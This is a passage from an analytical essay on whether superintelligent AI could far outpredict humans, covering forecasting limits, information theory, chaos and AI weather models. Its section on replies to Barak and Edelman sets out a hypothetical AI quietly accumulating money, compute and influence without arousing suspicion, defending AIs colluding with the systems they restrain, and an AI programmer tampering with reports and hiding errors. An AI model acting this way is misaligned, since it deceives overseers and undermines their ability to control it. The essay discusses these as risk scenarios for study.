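There is no general reason to think that the limit lies far above people. Anyone who claims it does has to show that the fields at issue contain regularities people haven't used, and Sotala's evidence doesn't show this for elections or wars. The most direct test would give a machine and a trained human team the same information. If the machine predicted much better, the team must have missed something in that information. If the machine did better only after gathering new facts, the team might do as well with those facts. A history of steady improvement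 can't settle the question, because better data and better reasoning usually arrive together.

### Is there a human level?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper's discussion of superintelligence begins with their objection that intelligence is poorly defined, especially across species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. In response, it cites a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), which uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a person. It is hard to say whether a 40-foot snake six inches wide is larger than a human, but a jumbo jet plainly is.

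This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" has no meaning, but it doesn't show how much the extra intelligence would achieve. Even a mind that exceeded ours by as much as a jet exceeds us in size could only draw at tic-tac-toe against someone who plays correctly.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some fields have irreducible error but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that there is no single human level, because talent varies so much. The most skilled person in a village of 100 would lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who would lose to the best in the world. Better tools and methods then raise the record again. Assuming that the current champion has reached the limit would be like concluding that the speed of light is 25 miles an hour because the fastest human runs at that speed.

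Broken records are weaker evidence than this suggests, because they also occur close to a limit. Suppose the lowest achievable Brier score on some set of questions is 0.20, and successive champions score 0.22, 0.205 and 0.201. Each sets a new record, but the third is only 0.001 from the limit. Whether the improvements are shrinking, and towards what score, matters more than whether records are broken. Larger populations produce more extreme talent. If skill followed a bell curve, the top person in a hundred would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, the top person in a million 4.8 and the top person in eight billion 6.3. But an error score has a floor, so further gains in skill may hardly lower the score.

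The AI Futures Project uses a short history of forecasting to show how often people would have underestimated the limit. In 1980, an observer might have chosen professional pundits as the best possible forecasters. By 2010 the natural choice would have been individual superforecasters, and by 2020 teams of them. Narayanan and Kapoor now choose teams with simple automated tools. This history makes further improvement likely, but does not show how large it would be. The AI Futures Project also says that the room left in forecasting "may not be very much", and that forecasting is more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than, for example, energy generation.

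The AI Futures Project is more confident that machines can learn faster from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop, as evidence that AI learns slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and it attributes the delay to the systems' inefficient learning rather than to the amount of experience driving requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect social knowledge to depend on slow experiments with people. The AI Futures Project responds that a sufficiently efficient learner might extract useful social science from the few hundred million conversations ChatGPT was already holding each day.

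If records of conversations give an AI system facts that no human team has, its minimum error could be lower than any human team's. However, these records are mostly observations of what people say and do. Finding out what a new drug or tax would cause often requires trying it, and the limits that societies place on such trials would still apply.

The disagreement affects how long human control could last. The AI Futures Project supports auditing, monitoring and similar measures, and in its scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it thinks these measures suit the early period, when AI systems are close to human level. Narayanan and Kapoor can rely on them for much longer because they expect people and AI to stay nearly equal in the fields they care about.

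### Counting the machine as part of the person

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this is roughly "true by construction". If the human side of the comparison includes whatever AI exists, every improvement in AI raises both sides equally, so no result could show that AI had surpassed the human side.

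A better test would remove each partner in turn. If the program does worse alone, the person is contributing something. People once passed this test in the chess tournaments that Barak and Edelman describe. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, promoted contests for teams of people and programs. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, he was still claiming in 2017 that such teams beat the strongest program playing alone, but people had stopped contributing anything useful around 2013.

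The objection doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction, which allows people only simple tools, but it does affect their general statement about intelligence, which doesn't limit the tools people can use. That statement may still fairly describe who holds power, since someone who owns a chess program can use its moves. But then it assumes that the owner can direct the system, so it can't also be evidence of that.

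The essay also disputes that speed explains where machines have overtaken people, citing protein structure prediction and theorem proving as fields where people were stuck at their own limits. More generally, it argues that we can't judge how random the world is when we understand less of it, because what looks like noise to us may have a pattern. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that people are near the limit of prediction, but it is equally a reason to distrust confident claims that the limit is far away, at least until someone finds the pattern.

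### Replies to Barak and Edelman

Barak and Edelman claimed that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range planning. Critics of their essay accepted parts of it, including that AI's relative strength will probably lie in short, well-defined tasks. One objection was that Barak and Edelman drew the wrong conclusion from their own curve. Two forecasters of different ability will score about the same on easy questions about next week and on hopeless ones about the far future. Between these extremes, where companies and governments may make most of their important choices, the better forecaster can score much higher.

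Another objection was to the comparison with chaotic systems. Weather forecasts fall back to a long-run average because the atmosphere keeps returning to the same range of states, whereas wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling around any average. Barak and Edelman replied that long-range outcomes have a part that a simple rule predicts well and a chaotic part that is just noise. This reply works for someone who only wants to forecast total growth, but it is less convincing for a competitor who can change the outcome, since a rule that projects an industry's growth doesn't predict which firm will invent the next product.

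Critics also questioned the comparison between Newton and Archimedes. Newton had more knowledge to build on and is assumed to have been about as intelligent. The comparison therefore shows that knowledge is valuable, but it can't show what a much greater intelligence would have done with the knowledge available to Archimedes. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the most powerful people are often not the cleverest, but can hire those who are. The Swedish executives' modest test scores may therefore understate how much intelligence their firms use.

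The objection with the most serious consequences was that an AI system could be dangerous without being better than people at long-range planning. A system with a harmful long-term goal and only ordinary foresight would have little reason to commit to an elaborate plan, because the future is hard to predict. It could instead gather money, computing power and influence, which are useful for almost any goal and needn't arouse suspicion, and wait for an opportunity. Its advantages in short tasks, such as breaking into computers or designing new technology, might then be enough. On this account, unpredictability makes a detailed plot less likely but does little to discourage the system from accumulating power.

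Barak and Edelman answered that ambitious people with the same short-term AI tools could do all of this too. Societies already restrain such people through law, security and the threat of retaliation, and similar methods might restrain an AI system not much more capable than its human-run rivals. The critics replied that if AI systems far surpass people at short tasks, the defenders will have to rely on AI as well. If many systems share the same faults, some of the defending AI systems may help the ones they are supposed to restrain.

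A system could also cause trouble within the short tasks it excels at. Suppose a company trains an AI programmer by rewarding it for how well its software seems to work in the first hour. The programmer might learn to write good software, or to hide errors and tamper with the reports. If the company discovers the tampering and trains against it, the system could become honest or just get better at hiding it. Barak and Edelman's side expected some of the damage to come to light, and thought companies would act because they would suffer much of the harm themselves, as they do with a dishonest employee. The critics doubted this would be enough, because a company can make the visible failures stop without learning whether it has removed their cause.

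## The view that the limit differs from field to field

Barak and Edelman and their critics agreed that AI's advantage would be larger in some kinds of work than in others. Some writers base their whole position on this variation. They doubt that general statements about human headroom are worth much and would rather work out which fields have a lot of it.

### Three quantities

One version of this view takes its mathematics from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that measures how much structure a stream of data has. It describes a prediction task by three quantities, all measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, each toss has only 0.88 bits of uncertainty, because it is slightly easier to guess.

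Suppose a forecaster uses some evidence, such as past prices, to predict what comes next. The irreducible error given that evidence, measured in bits, is h, and the uncertainty that the evidence removes is E.

The third quantity, C, is how much the forecaster has to keep track of. Possible bodies of evidence belong to the same group if they lead to the same forecast, and C is the uncertainty about which group the actual evidence belongs to. With eight equally likely groups, C is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of them. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* proves that C can be much larger than E but never smaller.

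Past tosses of a fair coin don't help anyone predict the next one, so h is 1 bit per toss and E is zero. Every history leads to the same forecast, so all histories fall into one group and C is also zero. A genius and a child can both forecast 50% and expect a Brier score of 0.25.

Anyone who notices the alternation in the sequence 010101… can predict every later digit, so h is zero. The histories fall into two groups, those that end in 0 and those that end in 1, and E and C are both 1 bit.

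*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) studies a sequence whose pattern is harder to see. The first two symbols record coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The third is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and the process then repeats with new tosses. Half of the symbols are 1s, and no symbol on its own gives any clue to any other. Someone who compared the symbols two at a time might mistake the sequence for pure noise, an error that *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) warns about.

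But a forecaster who knows the rule, and knows where each group of three begins, can predict every third symbol with certainty. This lowers h to two thirds of a bit per symbol and the average Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17. The forecaster can find where the groups begin by testing the rule from each of the three possible starting points. The rule holds only half the time from a wrong start, so the chance that it holds ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

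| Sequence | h (bits per symbol) | E (bits) | C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010101… | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two tosses, then the rule | 0.67 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Crutchfield and Feldman put E at 2 bits for the last sequence. The figure of 2.25 also includes what the forecaster gains from knowing where each group begins.

Extra intelligence helps only with the hidden rule, since the coin has no pattern and almost anyone can see the alternation. That advantage ends once somebody explains the rule, because even a schoolchild can then apply it. An explanation would help less if C were large, because a person might understand the method perfectly but still need a computer to keep track of the thousands of facts that determine which forecast applies.

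### What the ratio misses

Proponents of this framework focus mainly on the ratio E/C, which they call predictive efficiency. It is low when a forecaster must learn a lot to remove a little uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses 100 fair coins and then makes a biased coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads among the 100. To predict the biased coin as well as possible, a forecaster must distinguish 101 possible head counts, which makes C about 4.4 bits. But E is only about 0.007 bits, and knowing the count lowers the expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.2475.

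Proponents suggest that returns to intelligence are low in archaeology and long-range political forecasting, but they offer no measurements of either field. One critic objected that low returns in one field don't imply low returns overall, because an intelligent forecaster would say 50%, lose almost nothing and apply the intelligence to something else.

The ratio also doesn't measure how hard a pattern is to discover. E/C is 1 for both the alternating sequence and the one with the hidden rule, though only the second is hard to work out. C measures how much a forecaster must track once the rule is known, but much of the benefit of intelligence may come from discovering the rule.

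Measuring h in a real field is also hard. An observer who studied the hidden-rule sequence only in pairs would miss the pattern and estimate h at one bit per symbol, 50% more than the true figure. Crutchfield and Feldman list several other reasons why a process can seem more random than it is, including inaccurate instruments, too few observations and calculations that take too long. The experts' poor record in a field may reflect any of these problems.

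Pennekamp et al. (2019) make the same point about ecology, where you can't tell from a model's errors alone whether the system is unpredictable or the model fits it poorly. They propose estimating the best achievable forecast accuracy from the data alone, by measuring how irregularly the values rise and fall. This is practical for a long series of measurements of the same thing, such as the size of an animal population. Wars and elections are too few and too different from one another to form such a series.

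### What else intelligence needs

The three quantities are defined for a fixed body of evidence. Amodei is more interested in what an intelligent system could do to get better evidence, and in what would slow it down. He rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the opposite idea, that shortages of data and social obstacles would leave it with very little to add. In his view the truth lies somewhere between and varies by task. He names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

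- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for even a very powerful AI to predict much better than people and computers do today.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
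- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Several of these limits can loosen with time. Researchers might learn to run experiments in a dish that now require live animals, build instruments to collect the missing data, or improve the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects such limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but he expects it to find more ways around them over time, though never around physical law.

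The returns to intelligence then depend on the time period considered. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with one year of thinking and nine years of experiments that must be done one after another. A system that thinks instantly saves one year. If it also chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, it saves five and a half years. If it also invents a test that takes a tenth of the time, most of the remaining delay disappears, but inventing the test may itself take years.

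The example is also a reply to a common complaint among biologists, that AI can analyse their data but can't give them more or better data. Amodei has in mind a system that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing robots or people to run them. In the framework's terms, a successful experiment moves some uncertainty from h to E.

He thinks returns are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He notes that the same few people often make several of them, and that some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise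 it could be used to edit genes. Many of the successful projects were also small and started with little encouragement, which suggests to him that ingenuity mattered more than money.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Scientists who make one discovery attract funds and gifted students, which help them make the next. A missed opportunity is also much easier to see afterwards, when people have forgotten the other bacterial oddities that led nowhere. Amodei himself says that lack of support from other scientists often delayed discoveries by years, and cleverer researchers might have met the same indifference.

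### Which field is the exception

Anyone who sorts fields by how predictable they are also has to decide which kind is typical. Daniel Reeves, who once worked at Yahoo's research laboratory, addressed this question in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in AGI Friday in July 2026. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that forecasting has little room for improvement. He thinks most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather, and that a simple rule achieves most of the possible accuracy.

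His view goes back to a study he helped to write, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which looked at more than 7,000 American football games. The Las Vegas betting market predicted the final margin only 3% more accurately than a model that used only home advantage and the two teams' recent results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander answered that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched.

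Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a rare case in which machines could leave people far behind, but Reeves expects the same to happen in most fields. He sees chess, mathematics and programming as early examples and forecasting as a rare exception. He compares their argument to saying that superintelligence won't matter much because AI is not on course to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

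This limits what a forecasting contest can prove. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander called forecasting a great test of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because if AI levelled off at the standard of the best humans, that would suggest something special about that standard. But Reeves also expects AI to level off, slightly above the best humans, so a plateau near that standard would not favour their view of other fields over his. If AI went far beyond the best humans, all three would be wrong about forecasting, and Narayanan and Kapoor would also lose one of the two examples they chose for their general claim. Reeves limits his forecast to the next couple of years and allows that a true superintelligence might do better.

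He has some evidence for this view, since he could already write in July 2026 that AI was passing the best people at much of mathematics and coding. But computers can check the answers in these fields, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI does much worse where they can't. Neither side has listed the tasks and counted them, and the result would depend on how they divided work into tasks. A doctor's work might be one task or fifty, and some of the fifty, such as reading a scan, are much more like chess than others, such as persuading a patient to stop smoking.

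### Questions that sort a field

Five questions are more useful for judging how much prediction is limited in a field than asking whether the field resembles chess. One is how much randomness remains, given the evidence now available. Where almost none remains, a better mind could avoid the errors people make. Where a lot remains, it matters whether someone can gather the missing data and how long that takes, which can range from days for a poll to decades for a trial of a drug's long-term effects.

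Easy practice matters because a system may need many attempts to find a pattern. A chess program can play itself millions of times. Nobody can rerun an election to see whether a different forecast would have been better, so a learner can use only the elections that actually happen.

AI needs feedback to learn from practice, so its lead over people tends to be wider in fields where results can be checked quickly and reliably. Those checks also make it easier for people to evaluate the AI's work, so the fields with the largest gaps in skill may be among those where its work is easiest to judge.

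Finally, fields differ in whether whoever makes the prediction can also change the outcome. A forecaster who can't predict next week's weather can still keep a room at 20 degrees with a heater and a thermostat. In football, bettors can only estimate each team's chances, while a more skilled coach can improve his own team's. The three quantities describe the bettor's position, and they can badly understate how much intelligence helps a coach.

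The table gives rough answers for five fields.

| Field | Randomness left | Missing data | Practice | Checking | Power to change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None in the rules | None | Very cheap | Immediate | High |
| Betting on football | High | Little to gather | Past seasons only | After the match | None |
| Forecasting elections | Varies with the race | Polls can supply some | Few past cases | On election night | Very low |
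| Developing drugs | Unknown | Slow and costly to gather | Limited by experiments | Often takes years | High |
| Running a company | High | Much of it obtainable | Hard to repeat | Slow and disputed | High |

Chess and football betting are easy to place because nearly all the answers agree. Running a company is harder to place because the noise and slow feedback support Barak and Edelman's view, while the power to change the outcome counts against it. The advantage AI could gain there depends on how much of a company's success comes from foresight and how much from quick correction, which no one has measured.

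## What chaos rules out and what it leaves open

Nobody knows how far ahead the best possible forecaster could predict the course of a business or a war, but physicists can calculate this limit for some simpler systems. In a chaotic system, measurement errors grow exponentially no matter who makes the forecast, so chaos provides the most rigorous argument that prediction has a limit. That argument doesn't show how close people are to the limit, or how much someone can achieve without predicting far ahead.

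### How errors grow

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of a chaotic system is off by δ₀. While the error is still small, its size after a time t is about

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt).

Mathematicians call the rate λ the Lyapunov exponent. It is a property of the system, and a forecaster can't lower it by thinking harder. A detailed forecast becomes useless once its error is as large as the system's ordinary variation. If Δ is that size, setting δ(t) = Δ gives the predictability horizon, the time after which the forecast is no better than the long-run average:

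T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but T depends only on its logarithm. If errors double every day, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one day. Making it a thousand times smaller adds about ten days, and a million times smaller adds about twenty. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate. They guess that this is because computing power grew exponentially while the problem got exponentially harder.

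### A game of pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) does the calculations for an idealised game in which a ball bounces without friction among three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next.

Two balls move in parallel along paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved side of a disk of radius R at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R radians. Each ball leaves at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference, so their paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. After travelling a distance L to the next disk, the balls are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's measurements, this is 5d, so the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

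An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball were heading for a disk's centre, another ball 2.4 cm off its path would miss the disk. The calculation takes only school geometry, and a cleverer player gains nothing by being better at it.

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
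|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres (a thousand times better) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, the width of an atom (a million times better) | 11.9 |

A thousandfold improvement always extends the prediction by at most ln(1000)/ln(5), or about 4.3 bounces, and a millionfold improvement by at most about 8.6, because the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

Quantum mechanics allows something as heavy as a steel ball to have a position much more definite than the width of an atom, so Heninger is too strict when he cites it to treat that width as a fundamental limit. But the correction makes little difference, because a further millionfold improvement in precision would extend the prediction by only 8.6 bounces, and the atoms in the disks' surfaces are always jiggling.

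Logarithmic returns limit how far ahead an advantage reaches, but a small gain in range can still give a very large advantage on predictions that fall within it. After six bounces, a player who started with an error of 0.1 millimetres has no idea where the ball is, while one who started with an error of 0.1 micrometres knows its position to within about 1.6 millimetres. The second player would win nearly every bet on the sixth bounce but would have no advantage on the twentieth.

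### From chaos to a limit on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson generalise from such cases. Every forecast starts with some error, because instruments have finite precision, theories are approximate, computers round off numbers and outside forces disturb the system. If a system is provably chaotic, these errors make detailed prediction fail after a certain time, however intelligent the forecaster. Someone who can't predict the results of an action can't plan around them, so Heninger and Johnson conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns in chaotic systems.

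*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this to a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI system says something to make a listener use a slightly different tone with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that can kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan absurd because some event in the chain would be unpredictable to any intelligence. It acknowledges, however, that few people's worries about AI depend on a plan like this.

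Heninger and Johnson qualify their argument by noting that a chaotic system's long-run statistics may be quite predictable even when nobody can predict what it will do at a given moment. A standard textbook example is a crude model of an insect population. If x is this year's population as a share of the maximum, next year's is 4x(1 − x). Errors double each year on average, so a measurement accurate to one part in a million is useless after about 20 years. Yet for almost any starting value, the population is below a quarter of the maximum in exactly one third of years. The best forecaster can therefore only give a one-in-three chance that it will be that low in 50 years, with an expected Brier score of 0.22. That frequency is enough for someone who only needs to know how often to prepare for a bad year.

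In other chaotic systems, even the statistics may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts. Heninger and Johnson think some regularities survive even there, such as the way energy is distributed among the eddies in a turbulent fluid. They allow that a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, though it could not recover the detail that chaos destroys.

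Whether chaos limits a forecast also depends on how quickly errors grow compared with how far ahead anyone needs to see. The slow churning of rock that drives earthquakes and volcanoes may be chaotic, but AI Impacts doubts that prediction errors grow noticeably in less than 100,000 years. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure. So even if a system is chaotic, people may fail to predict it for other reasons.

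AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people with AI advisers could compete with a superintelligence, as Barak and Edelman conclude. People are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. On this view, chaos may make the gap in skill smaller than one would expect, but there is no reason to think the gap is close to zero.

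### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-measured case, and its predictability is more limited than the formula for T suggests. With a fixed λ, forecasters could always predict further ahead by measuring more finely. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that this is not true of the atmosphere, because errors grow fastest at the smallest scales and then spread to larger ones. The errors that remain after finer measurement therefore grow faster. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added four days to the forecast, and each later one added half as much as the one before, then even endless improvements would add only eight days in total.

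*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how this happens in detailed simulations. Tiny errors grow fastest where moist air rises and rain forms, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two nearly identical runs are unrelated. Waves and the outflow from cloud tops spread the differences, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns have diverged. Selz and Craig use "butterfly effect" only for this process. Ordinary chaos, in which errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, sets no final limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

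The well-known two-week limit on weather forecasts is not firmly established. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere. More realistic simulations give a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

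Forecasters have not reached that limit. The errors in their starting conditions are still large enough that ordinary error growth dominates, with a doubling time of about a day. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect takes over only when those errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Vonich and Hakim describe another study, which found that a tenfold reduction would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Useful forecasts now reach nine or ten days, so they could improve by several days, but most of that gain depends on better measurements.

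### What AI weather models added

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the movement of the air, while AI models learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced an AI model that produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. The model beat the most accurate single-forecast physics-based system then in regular use on 90% of 1,380 measures. According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), AI models now outperform the best physics-based ones for up to ten days ahead and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

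These comparisons are between computer programs and don't include human forecasters. Professional forecasters have relied on physics-based programs for decades, so the relevant human benchmark is a team of experts with a supercomputer. Such teams were still improving when AI models arrived. The AI models then did better by learning from weather records that meteorologists already had, so some of the earlier error could be reduced without new measurements. But Selz and Craig describe Pangu-Weather, the first AI model to overtake the leading physics-based system, as only slightly better.

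These models also undermined an earlier argument about the limits of prediction. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well just by learning from past data, and one estimate put the necessary record at 10³⁰ years. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such estimates assumed a forecaster who searches the past for a day that closely matches today. Neural networks don't need a close match, because they learn a general rule and can apply what they learn from one region to another, so those estimates don't apply to them.

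*GraphCast* reported better predictions of tropical cyclones and extreme temperatures, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the things AI models fail to forecast. A physics-based program can still apply its equations to a storm unlike any on record, but a neural network has no examples of such a storm to learn from.

### Accurate forecasts without the butterfly

Selz and Craig tested whether AI models reproduce the butterfly effect. They ran five forecasts from 26 June 2021 whose starting conditions differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In their most detailed physics-based simulation, the spread among the five, measured by the energy of the differences in wind, grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. None of the six AI models reproduced this growth in a physically realistic way. In some, the spread grew only slowly, as if there were no limit to how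 far ahead the weather could be predicted. In others, it grew faster because of numerical noise, and in two of these the faster growth disappeared when the model ran on a different type of processor.

Anyone who took the models with slow error growth at face value would greatly overestimate how far ahead forecasts could reach with near-perfect measurements. This hardly affects those models' forecasts today, because after about two days errors grew at similar rates in all the models, AI and physics-based, and that later, slower growth dominates at present levels of measurement error.

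Chen and colleagues report that four newer models, which generate a range of possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of AI and physics. In the other three, the small-scale spread was already near its maximum at the start, so it had little room to grow.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this flaw helps explain why AI forecasts are so good. The training data leave out most small, fast motions, so a network learns the average effect of clouds on large weather patterns without simulating the clouds. This avoids the rapid errors that simulated clouds would introduce. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. Networks trained on complete data reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the large variables were about seven times worse than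 those of networks trained on coarse data.

Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts of large-scale patterns for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time. The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so accumulated small errors may explain part of the difference. Still, it may be possible to forecast next week's storms without being able to simulate every cloud that far ahead.

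### Forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. They ran GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. For a smaller set of runs, they made the adjustments using 32 days of weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

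The method requires knowing the weather in advance, so it can't be used to forecast. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that some starting conditions lead to a good long forecast, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time. The adjusted conditions also helped much less in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, where the error fell by at most 21%. If the adjustments had only corrected mistakes in the measured weather, they should have helped both models about equally, so some of them must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

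In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting conditions. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better fit doesn't show whether the starting conditions or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. Forecasters might one day use the technique to estimate starting conditions more accurately.

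The hindsight forecasts are weak evidence against Lorenz's limit because the version of GraphCast in these experiments has a grid too coarse to represent a thundercloud, and the limit depends on errors that begin at that scale. So far, AI has produced better forecasts within the known horizon with less computing, but no one has shown that it extends the horizon.

### Steering a chaotic system

Sensitivity to small disturbances ruins long forecasts, but it also means a well-chosen push can have a large effect. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped computers would make it possible to control the weather. People often quote him as saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 1999) attributes the line to him, but Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces it to the physicist Freeman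 Dyson's recollection of a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. The words are Dyson's summary of the idea, not a direct quotation.

Dyson himself thought that von Neumann was wrong, because a small push to a chaotic system would only turn one chaotic motion into another. Dubé and Després call this the traditional wisdom until 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for doing what Dyson had ruled out. It relies on the fact that a chaotic system typically has an infinite number of regular motions available to it, called unstable periodic orbits. A system exactly on one of these orbits would repeat the same motion forever, but the slightest disturbance makes it drift away, like a pencil balanced on its tip. The method has five steps:

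1. Observe the system and choose an unstable orbit worth holding.
2. Measure how fast the system drifts away when it is slightly off the orbit, and how a small change to some adjustable setting, such as a voltage, shifts its next position.
3. Let the system run until it happens to pass close to the orbit, as a chaotic system eventually will.
4. Change the setting by just enough to cancel the expected drift.
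5. Measure again and repeat.

In the insect example, let next year's population be rx(1 − x), where x is this year's population and r is a growth rate, normally 4, that a keeper can adjust slightly, perhaps by changing the food supply. A population of exactly 0.75 stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it is off by a small amount d, it will be off by about −2d the next year. Raising r by a small amount s adds about 0.1875s to next year's population, so the keeper can cancel the deviation by setting 0.1875s = 2d, which means changing r by about 10.7d.

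Suppose the population comes within range at 0.745. Left alone, it would be 0.760 the next year, twice as far from the target of 0.75. If the keeper lowers r by 0.053, little more than 1%, the population will be 0.7498 instead. The next correction is less than a twentieth as large. The main drawback is the wait, since the population comes within 0.005 of the target only about once in 136 years.

In systems with more dimensions, the controller may have even less to do. Dubé and Després compare the task to bringing a ball bearing to rest on a saddle. The ball rolls towards the middle from the front or back without help, so the controller only has to stop it from falling off the sides.

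This kind of control needs a forecast only one step ahead. If the keeper can measure the population only to within 0.001, chaos makes forecasts worthless beyond about ten years. But by measuring every year with that same precision, the keeper can hold the population within about 0.002 of the target indefinitely.

Experimenters have used the method on a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a loop of heated fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015). *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies it to keeping a spacecraft in orbit. However, *Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* notes that noise can occasionally throw the system far from the target orbit, and the controller then has to wait for it to return.

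Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. This keeps the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic, so the 12-bounce limit on prediction hardly affects their scores. AI Impacts expects that a machine could beat them only by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaotic parts even better. City planners also try to avoid chaos when they design roads to keep traffic flowing smoothly.

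### When control is out of reach

The keeper of the insects has three advantages: fast feedback, access to a setting that affects the outcome, and a good local model, meaning an accurate idea of what a small change will do next. Delay alone can ruin control. If each measurement arrives five years late, the keeper must estimate the present population from old data, and the error doubles five times. The smallest deviation the keeper can achieve then rises from 0.002 to about 0.06, too far from the target for the simple rule to work well.

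An economy may present all three problems. Governments publish figures for national output months after the events they describe and often revise them. A change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect. It also affects millions of households and firms at once, so it can't cancel a disturbance in one industry without creating others elsewhere. The local model is unreliable too, because people change their behaviour when they expect a policy to change. AI Impacts makes a similar point about markets, where a pattern may not last once traders have found it and responded to it.

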